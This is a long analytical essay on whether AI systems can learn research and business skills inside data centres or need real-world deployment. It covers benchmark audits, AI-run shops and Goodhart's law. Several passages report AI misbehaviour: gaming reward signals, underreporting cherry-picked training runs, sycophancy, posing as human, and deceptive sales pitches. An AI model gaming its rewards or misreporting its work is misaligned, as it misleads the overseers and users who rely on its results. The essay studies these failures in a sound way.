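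GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and the technique seems to have been copied from older methods. According to Owen's longer report of the same title (2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. This deliberately produces regressional failure, because even if a technique has no effect, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average run. An automated laboratory that relied on such reports would promote useless techniques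 and record steady progress. It could catch this particular trick without outside data by rerunning the winning technique several times and ignoring the original score.

Later models did better but had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the human method, and it got the highest score with a partial version of it, without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so the models evidently still had difficulty carrying out a known idea, as well as thinking of one.

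In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no single score to raise. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer it. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. The unpublished papers' own authors reviewed the results and scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

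The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could exist. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their work wasn't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, though they had spent less than half of their model budget. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

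Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, whereas Epoch AI's test did. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. The study is small, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the researchers disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, experts who had spent months on the same questions are unusually well qualified to judge the answers.

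These tests used models from the summer of 2026, and more recent evidence points to rapid change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

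A laboratory can double its pace without AI inventing a new way to learn, because much of research is engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If that judgement takes a fifth of the work and stays at human speed, automating everything else can speed research up by at most a factor of five. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a similar division of work at Anthropic, which said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. An AI that learns as efficiently as a person would probably be such a shift.

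None of this shows that missing data is what limits automated invention. Epoch AI's models had a clear score, plenty of computing power and a problem they could study entirely inside a data centre, but they still failed. They were weak at research, an ability that is improving quickly, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. If someone invented a much better learner, Reed's argument would still hold only if that learner's speed on digital tasks did not reliably predict its speed elsewhere. Researchers could start to measure this now by checking, across a dozen existing learning methods, whether those that need the fewest examples in software also need the fewest in a laboratory, a warehouse or a support department.

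## Whether organisations and markets can be simulated

AI systems in a data centre can't spend five years running a thousand real companies, but they could simulate a thousand overnight. If that practice made them good at managing real companies, missing records would matter much less. Reed doubts that it would, because the systems couldn't tell whether practice was improving them, and because some of the data they need exist only once people in a market make choices. These arguments need separate answers, since better tests might solve the first problem but can't reveal choices nobody has made yet.

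### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Reed's evidence about measurement comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. A model receives the description and the code, writes a change (a "patch"), and succeeds if the patch passes tests that the model can't see. Reed writes that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the patches that pass these tests.

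The figure matches a study by METR (2026), which recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems, and 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the patches by people, which showed that their judgements were noisy, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below their test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches didn't fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

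METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises.

Acceptance rates rose along with test scores, so the study doesn't support Reed's suggestion that scores can rise without any rise in the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Acceptance rose by about 10 percentage points a year less than test scores, and METR calls even this difference weak evidence. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4 points with a standard error of 12, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the scores. The tests exaggerated how good the models were, but they were a reasonable guide to which models were better. Four reviewers were enough to discover the exaggeration, so an AI company would need only a little outside judgement to correct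 its scores for code.

Automatic tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. METR had found only one valid patch that the tests rejected among 27 problems, but its check was small, and OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models kept failing.

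OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recite some of the problems or their solutions. In one case, GPT-5.2 passed an almost impossible test by remembering a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If 80% of the tasks were solved and 30% are broken, at least 10% of the tasks were solved despite being broken.

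Part of this audit could have taken place inside an isolated data centre. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers identified 249. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agent-led review in 4.1%. This weakness in AI review matters because a system training against the tests would learn to exploit the tasks with this fault.

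### Building a closer proxy

The AI coding company Cognition tried to build maintainers' judgement into the test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each. A patch that fails any blocking requirement gets zero, while other requirements add to or subtract from a weighted score. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grader also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they ought to fail, and checks that the patch hasn't changed unrelated files. An AI model grades style and design.

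In one task, a model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer classed this as a blocking fault.

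The task writers also tried to get lazy or wrong solutions past their graders, and asked Cognition's AI agent to find more ways to do it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43% more blocking requirements, and more emphasis on things a competent developer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug where it occurs a second time. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter test also separated the models more, widening the gap between the best and worst of the eight compared from about 11 points to 28. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

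FrontierCode is evidence that people can make a proxy much better by working hard on it. It also fits Reed's argument, because the improvement came from more than 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, which a sealed data centre couldn't have supplied. Its scores are still predictions of what a maintainer would accept, made partly by AI graders, and nobody has to maintain the code for three years afterwards.

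### Simulated shops and real ones

Businesses provide a more direct comparison, because AI models have run both simulated and real ones. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the two founders of the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, describes a simulated vending machine. The model running it starts with $500, pays $2 a day, emails suppliers, sets prices and arranges restocking. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' replies and chooses each product's usual price, its normal sales and how sharply sales fall when the price rises. A formula then calculates each day's purchases, adjusting for weather, weekday and variety.

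Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model was erratic. In its worst run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee it was still being charged.

Soon afterwards Anthropic and Andon Labs had a slightly newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost, and for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Vending-Bench could not have prepared a model for those customers, because it simulates purchases with a formula that doesn't include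 haggling. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* later manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Anthropic then upgraded the model, gave it customer-management software and appointed a second AI as the project's chief executive. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared across machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The improvement took months of trading with real customers, as Reed would predict, but at only a handful of machines.

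Later and larger trials went worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000 and human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, outdoor-seating permits and job advertisements competently, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no menu item used. In about a month Mona spent over $16,000 and took in $5,700. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained the loss, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI model alone cost as much as customers spent.

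At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an AI manager dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that the manager had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. A simulation could easily expose such forgetting, which also caused much of Mona's bad ordering.

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used stronger models and let them invent their own online businesses and trade with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so a model that did nothing would have ranked higher. Most human founders would also be losing money after three days, so the result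 is weak evidence about the models' business sense.

These cases don't measure how much performance drops between simulation and reality, because the models, businesses and lengths of trial all differ. A café has to attract customers, for example, while Vending-Bench supplies them. A fair test would run the same ten models in a real shop and in a simulation of that shop, and check whether they ranked the same in both. Until somebody does that, the real trials mainly show what the simulations left out.

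### How rough can a simulation be?

The case for using simulations doesn't depend on their being perfect. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, which helps less with business plans than with proofs, but still helps. An AI system can check whether a business would run out of cash under its plan's assumptions, and reject thousands of plans that fail, even if it can't determine whether the assumptions are true.

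Sceptics call the remaining problem a catch-22, because they think models don't understand messy real situations well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from those situations. *Transformer* cites a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The cars' development resembled AlphaZero's but took decades, because safety limited how quickly each version could learn from real roads.

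The catch-22 is too strict if a small amount of data is enough to build a useful simulation that can then be improved step by step. One reader of Reed's essay reported doing this successfully while training an AI on a task with slow real-world feedback. The reader had the AI write a crude simulation of the system, checked it against the limited data available, and trained the AI on it. The reader stressed that the task was far from the frontier of science and didn't treat the story as proof.

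Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a much better documented example in *AutoVend*. Their simulator has 20 vending machines in factories, universities, homes, shops and offices, and is built from six months of sales records from 99 real machines. To test it, they estimated customers' behaviour from earlier records and predicted sales for eight later weeks at 67 machines. The simulated total came within 0.7% of real sales. Weekly errors for individual machines added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's average from the previous four weeks.

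So the simulator reproduces customers' past behaviour fairly well. But an agent that runs the machines changes the prices, and Shi and colleagues had not tested how customers respond to price changes. They chose the price sensitivity themselves, setting it between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site. A sensitivity of 3 means that raising a price by 1% makes a product about 3% less attractive. An agent could therefore become very good at exploiting this assumed sensitivity, which may not match how real customers respond.

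How much that would matter depends on how wrong the number is. Take a simplified case in which a drink costs 5 yuan to buy and sales are proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, where ε is the sensitivity. The most profitable price is 5 × ε/(ε − 1). An agent that practised with ε = 2.4 would charge 8.57 yuan:

| Customers' true sensitivity | Best price | Profit at 8.57 yuan, as a share of the best possible |
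|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 8.57 | 100% |
| 3.5 | 7.00 | 88% |
| 6 | 6.00 | 42% |

A moderately wrong simulation reduces the agent's profit very little here, but a badly wrong one reduces it by more than half. A short trial would show whether the simulation is badly wrong. A machine that sells 100 drinks at 7 yuan should sell about 61 at 8.57 yuan if the price sensitivity is 2.4, but only about 30 if it is 6. The real machines in the records sold about 12 items a day, so a trial on one machine could distinguish between these cases in a few weeks.

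This is also why practice worlds may need variety more than realism. An agent that has practised only with a sensitivity of 2.4 learns a single price. If the sensitivity differs in every practice world and the agent can't see it, it does best by learning to try two prices and compare the results. That habit still works in a world that matches none of the simulated ones. Robotics researchers similarly randomise friction, weight and lighting in simulation so that a robot's controller can cope with a real room. Forethought expects AI systems to build enormous numbers of such worlds, and to draw on the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI so that some of the worlds resemble real jobs.

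Training in varied simulations prepares an agent only for differences that the designer thought to include, or similar ones. A designer who varied prices, weather and delivery times across ten thousand simulated worlds could still leave out customers who lie. Using language models to play the customers and staff would add some of this human behaviour, but a model playing an employee might be unrealistically reliable, reading every memo and never arriving late. After an agent fails in real use because a customer lied or an employee was late, the designer can add that behaviour to every later simulation. This takes a little contact with real people for each kind of surprise, much less than deploying AI throughout the economy, though nobody knows how many kinds there are.

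AutoVend also suggests that agents haven't yet learned all they could from existing simulations. Over 180 simulated days, four of the five models that Shi and colleagues tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. They had trouble keeping their orders in proportion to sales and turning what they observed into better rules. A model could practise these general skills even if the simulated customers were only roughly realistic.

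### What Mises and Hayek argued

Reed's other argument would hold even if agents had mastered every simulation. He says it is basically the economist Friedrich Hayek's point, and adds in a footnote that Ludwig von Mises made it first. He also admits that he isn't sure he understands it well. Both economists were writing about socialist planning, but they made different claims.

Mises's 1920 essay *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* argues that choosing between methods of production requires money prices. A person can decide directly whether to have more bread or more wine. But deciding whether to build a railway, and along which route, requires comparing steel, coal, land and many kinds of labour in a common unit. Money prices supply that unit, and they arise when owners exchange these things. If the state owns all the means of production, nobody exchanges them, so they have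 no prices. Mises concluded that "without a pricing mechanism, there is no economic calculation", however well-meaning or clever the planners are.

In his 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued that the relevant information about people's preferences and resources is spread among millions of people. If one mind had all of it, he wrote, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. Much of this information concerns particular times and places, like a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the person on the spot. It also goes out of date quickly. So the people who have it must be free to act on it, and they can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When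 tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without having to know why.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange later answered that a computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second. This doesn't address Hayek's objection, which was about how to get the numbers to put into the equations. For the same reason, more computing power in a data centre doesn't answer Reed.

However, neither essay quite supports Reed. Mises imagined an economy without markets for machines and land, whereas an AI company operates in an economy full of markets and can buy records of billions of prices. Hayek's shipper already knows about the half-empty vessel, so the knowledge exists even though the data centre lacks it. Reed needs a stronger claim, closer to the one Hayek made in a 1968 lecture, that competition is a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know.

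### Hidden facts and facts that don't exist yet

The distinction between private records and results that don't exist yet applies to customers' preferences too. The most a regular customer would pay for coffee may be hidden, but the café can ask, infer it from past purchases or buy data from a payment company. The customer doesn't yet know whether they will like a drink that nobody has invented, and no database records it, because such inputs, in Reed's words, "just don't exist anywhere yet".

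He argues that to practise running a business, an AI system has to learn how people respond to what it does, and that no simulator can generate those responses in advance. His reason is that the responses depend on preferences and knowledge that people reveal only by choosing, some of which form only as they choose.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be predictable before it exists. Next year's solar eclipses don't exist yet, but astronomers can predict their times to the second. How predictable a person's future choice is depends on how much of it is determined by things already known, by things that are hidden, and by chance events along the way. Reed's argument is fully correct only about the part that depends on chance.

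Chance can have a large effect on which products succeed. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. They divided some of the participants among eight separate "worlds", where each person saw how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. The worlds began identically but produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could end up almost anywhere. Nobody could have predicted the hit in a particular world from information about the listeners, because early downloads, which were partly luck, influenced later ones. A simulator could still have learned that popular songs attract more downloads, that good songs have an advantage, and that early downloads help a song succeed.

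Reed's analogy is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing strategies that fail within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected. Research on Diplomacy, a similar seven-player game of alliances, gives his point some support. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an AI to play Diplomacy entirely against copies of itself. Its way of playing was reasonable but incompatible with the equally reasonable play of agents trained on human games. More practice against itself wouldn't have helped, because the game has several stable conventions and the simulation contains no information about which one people use. A year later Meta's Cicero, which learned partly from records of human games, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in 40 online games. It needed human data, but could get it from existing records.

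Firms have conventions too, such as how blunt a memo may be or which promises a supplier takes seriously. An AI in a sealed data centre would have plenty of writing to learn the common ones from. The conventions of a particular company would be harder to learn, as would any that emerge once a large share of managers are AI systems.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a vending machine operator stocks a machine according to a sales forecast, and customers buy more from a full machine than from a half-empty one. If the forecast is low, the operator stocks less, which reduces sales and makes the forecast seem correct. AutoVend's records contain an effect of this sort. Shi and colleagues estimate that a fully stocked machine would sell about 1.42 times as much as a typical real one.

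Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper and gave it a mathematical form. An ordinary learner minimises its average error on data from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on the model θ that somebody has put to use, so the error to minimise is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is an observed outcome and ℓ(z; θ) is how badly the model predicted it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on new data leaves it unchanged.

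Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down if the data react weakly enough to the model and the error measure is suitably well behaved. For a machine stocked according to a sales forecast, the reaction is weak enough if one extra forecast sale produces less than one extra real sale. Suppose a machine stocked for a forecast of x sales a week sells 60 + 0.4x, and the operator uses each week's sales as the next forecast. A forecast of 50 produces 80 sales, then 92, then 96.8, and the forecast and sales eventually settle at 100. If sales are instead 1.2x − 20, a forecast of exactly 100 is still correct, but a forecast of 90 produces 88 sales, then 85.6, and continues down until the machine is empty, while a forecast of 110 climbs until the machine is full.

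An accurate forecast is therefore not always useful. Someone who looked only at records from half-empty machines could predict their sales very well without learning how much fuller machines would sell. The Lucas critique is the same point applied to governments. To estimate an action's effect, the learner needs records in which the action varied. Shi and colleagues had such records because some shelves were fuller than others, so they could estimate the effect of fuller shelves on sales without running an experiment.

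If a data centre has records of many firms doing many different things, performative effects are therefore an obstacle in principle only when nobody has tried the action before or when the scale is new. One café that predicts a craze for cold coffee can profit from it, but the records of its success don't show what happens when ten thousand cafés receive the same prediction from the same AI system. They will all stock cold coffee, and most will have to throw some away.

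### How well can models predict buyers?

The claim that market choices can't be simulated is partly empirical, and researchers have begun to test it. In 2025 Benjamin Maier, Ulf Aslak and colleagues had language models play consumers in 57 surveys about personal-care products, which 9,300 people had already answered. The models gave unrealistic answers when asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then let them answer in words and converted the words into ratings. These ratings agreed with people's about 90% as well as a repeat of the human surveys would have. This is an impressive prediction of survey answers, but those answers are only a proxy for purchases, because people often say they would buy things that they then don't buy.

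Predicting individuals is harder. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) made "digital twins" of Americans by giving language models each person's answers to many earlier questions. In 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did, which is a serious defect for anyone looking for an unusual niche.

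AutoVend's simulated buyers are a statistical formula rather than language models. It has the advantage of real purchase data, and the pattern is similar: errors nearly cancel out in the total but are large for one machine in one week. It also predicts sales of products that the machines already sold. It estimates a product's popularity from past sales, and pulls the estimates for products with few sales towards the average for their type. A new drink would get that average, so the simulator couldn't predict whether it would sell well or badly.

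Many decisions depend on the total. A company that markets toothpaste to ten million people doesn't need to know which of them will buy it. But an organisation also depends on particular people. The success of a reorganisation may depend on whether one engineer resigns, and a correlation of 0.2 is little help in predicting that.

### Acting before the answer is known

Human founders also have to act before they know what customers want, because they can't observe choices that nobody has made. Some of them are evidently good at starting companies anyway, so missing market data doesn't make skill impossible. Reed can reply that founders learned from earlier real ventures and keep learning after they launch, which an AI in a sealed data centre can't do.

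Evidence suggests that founders learn less from real practice than one might expect. Paul Gompers and colleagues studied founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. First-time founders succeeded 18% of the time, those who had failed before 20%, and those who had succeeded before 30%. If real practice were the main source of skill, founders who had failed should have beaten first-time founders by more than two percentage points. Perhaps the successful ones were better to begin with, although success also brings better staff and easier funding the next time. Even the best group failed most of the time, so an AI system wouldn't have to be right very often to match them.

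In a competition, an AI only has to predict better than its rivals. Suppose an AI-run company and a human-run company each design ten products, predict how well each will do and launch the most promising one. The AI's predictions correlate with real success at 0.5 and the humans' at 0.3, both of which are poor. The AI's product beats the humans' about 59% of the time. This advantage is barely noticeable over one launch, but over a hundred launches the AI company has about a 96% chance of winning more than half.

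Those figures assume that the launches are independent and that no single failure is ruinous. A company that sells snacks, advertisements or phone apps roughly meets those conditions, and can correct its predictions as the sales come in. Someone who takes over a car manufacturer makes a few enormous decisions that affect one another, and may get one result in five years. With an advantage of 59 to 41, the better forecaster would still lose that contest about two times in five.

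## Whether real-world deployment supplies a true signal

Reed's remedy is to deploy AI systems in the economy and let them learn from the results. Reed argues that what ultimately counts is whether people vote for something or buy it, and whether it makes money. If that is right, deployment replaces the proxy with the goal itself, and a patient enough AI company can stop worrying about Goodhart's law.

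Whether deployment supplies a true signal depends on what the company wants to know. A vote count shows by definition whether an AI system can win an election, but it is a proxy for whether the system would govern well. Reed is writing mostly about ability, so he can fairly ask whether the system can win. But a system trained on votes and sales gets better at winning votes and making sales, and people want more from governments and companies than that.

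### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They object to rewards based on "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. For the support department, a grounded reward would depend on whether the fault went away rather than on a manager's opinion of the reply.

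They expect such signals to be plentiful. A health assistant could use resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor could use exam results. They also list profit, sales and likes, among others.

Several of these are standard examples of Goodhart's law. To address this, Silver and Sutton propose that the system maximise a mixture of grounded signals and adjust the mixture using feedback from its users, such as how satisfied they are. A little human feedback could then steer a great deal of learning, and people could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Their proposal is a way of revising the proxy, and it works only if the users' feedback reflects what is good for them.

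In a LessWrong post, bturtel also argues that superintelligence requires exploration and feedback from the real world. One reader replied that nobody has ever compared all the data people already have, so AI could probably go somewhat beyond human knowledge in every field before it needed new data.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, the month Silver and Sutton's paper appeared, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

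OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the update it discusses added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and other changes may have contributed, so the case doesn't show how much sycophancy the button signal caused on its own.

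The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It watched early use and feedback for two days, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

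An A/B test is an experiment on real customers, which is normally the right way to detect a causal failure. This one failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people did like them. OpenAI concluded that it should be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B test looks good, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and test for sycophancy directly. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

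The episode partly supports Reed, since a few days of wide use exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. But it also shows that real customers can supply a misleading reward.

### Engagement

Social media companies have been optimising on real users for much longer. Their ranking systems mostly predict what a person will click on or reply to. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) warn that there may be a large gap between clicks or replies and anything worth optimising for. In their method, the designer first decides what counts as value, then treats it as a hidden quantity that the observable signals only indicate. They tried the method on Twitter with millions of users.

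*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) describes an audit that compared the tweets Twitter's engagement algorithm chose for users with the newest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked the users which tweets they wanted to see. The algorithm amplified angry and hostile political tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

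*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds, found an even wider gap. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they arranged for themselves were less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds were. Showing posts in random order would have come closer to what these people asked for than maximising engagement.

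However, what people say they want is also a proxy. Someone may tell a researcher that they want serious journalism and still be glad to watch a silly video after work. The two measures disagree, so at least one mismeasures what is good for the user, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Profit and votes

Profit seems a better measure than clicks because customers are spending their own money, but a company can raise its profit without serving customers any better. Suppose 300 subscribers want to cancel a $20-a-month service in one month, and the company makes them do it by phone. If a third of them give up, the company collects an extra $2,000 that month from people who no longer want the service.

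Deception is another way to do it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played 20 audience members who chose between competing messages, and the training reinforced the winning messages. A separate model then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

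In one of the sales experiments, the simulated customers chose the trained Llama's pitches over the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Human volunteers also chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In the election task, both models won votes and produced roughly a quarter more disinformation. On social media, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but Llama's fell.

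El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for competitive success, but their sales results don't fit that description very well. Over 97% of Llama's pitches contained no detected misrepresentation, so most of its advantage must have come from something else. With one training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved. The experiment is good evidence that training on sales can make a model less honest, even when honest pitches would have sold almost as much. It doesn't measure profit, which also depends on refunds, lawsuits and repeat business.

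Profit can eventually reflect dishonesty, because some dishonest companies lose their customers. But the informative signal is that later loss, which isn't in the data when a system is trained on this quarter's sales. El and Zou also point out that the public usually bears the harm from deception, and a company may be held responsible only if a court finds it liable. The harm might therefore never affect the company's profit.

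### Which failures deployment cures

The coding company Cursor trains its model Composer on live users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they use real programmers because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. The reward depends on signals such as whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In an A/B test, edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

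Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail a task, because that avoided a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

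Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect. When a model exploits a flaw in the reward, a simulation records a higher score, while people trying to get work done notice that it isn't getting done. This is a good argument when users can see the failure, as programmers usually can, but it doesn't apply when a model flatters a user who enjoys it.

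Of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, deployment helps most with extremal failures. It provides observations from the states the system reaches, including those where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did before, although the company may discover that change only after it has happened. Deployment also reduces regressional failures when there are many results, because luck averages out much more over a million ratings than over ten product launches.

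Whether deployment helps with causal failures depends on what the company measures. It can run experiments on real customers, which it couldn't do in a sealed data centre, but an experiment that records only the proxy will make the company more confident in its mistake. Deployment also creates new opportunities for manipulation, because a model can exploit any step that turns users' behaviour into a score.

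Adversarial failures get worse in deployment, because outsiders have more reason to manipulate a live reward than a test inside a data centre. If a support system's reward comes from customer reviews, customers can demand a refund in exchange for five stars, and competitors can post bad reviews.

### Waiting a year to judge a year's work

Programmers react to an edit within the hour, but organisational results are slow, scarce and hard to attribute to one cause, even when AI runs the organisation. Putting AI in charge also means that developers have to evaluate each new model. Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that models can now work on a task for hours or days, so testing them can take just as long. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown expects models that work for weeks or indefinitely. Brown (2026) writes in *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for a Stanford course,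 that the only way to know for sure what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. By the same reasoning, judging how an agent manages a company for a year takes a year.

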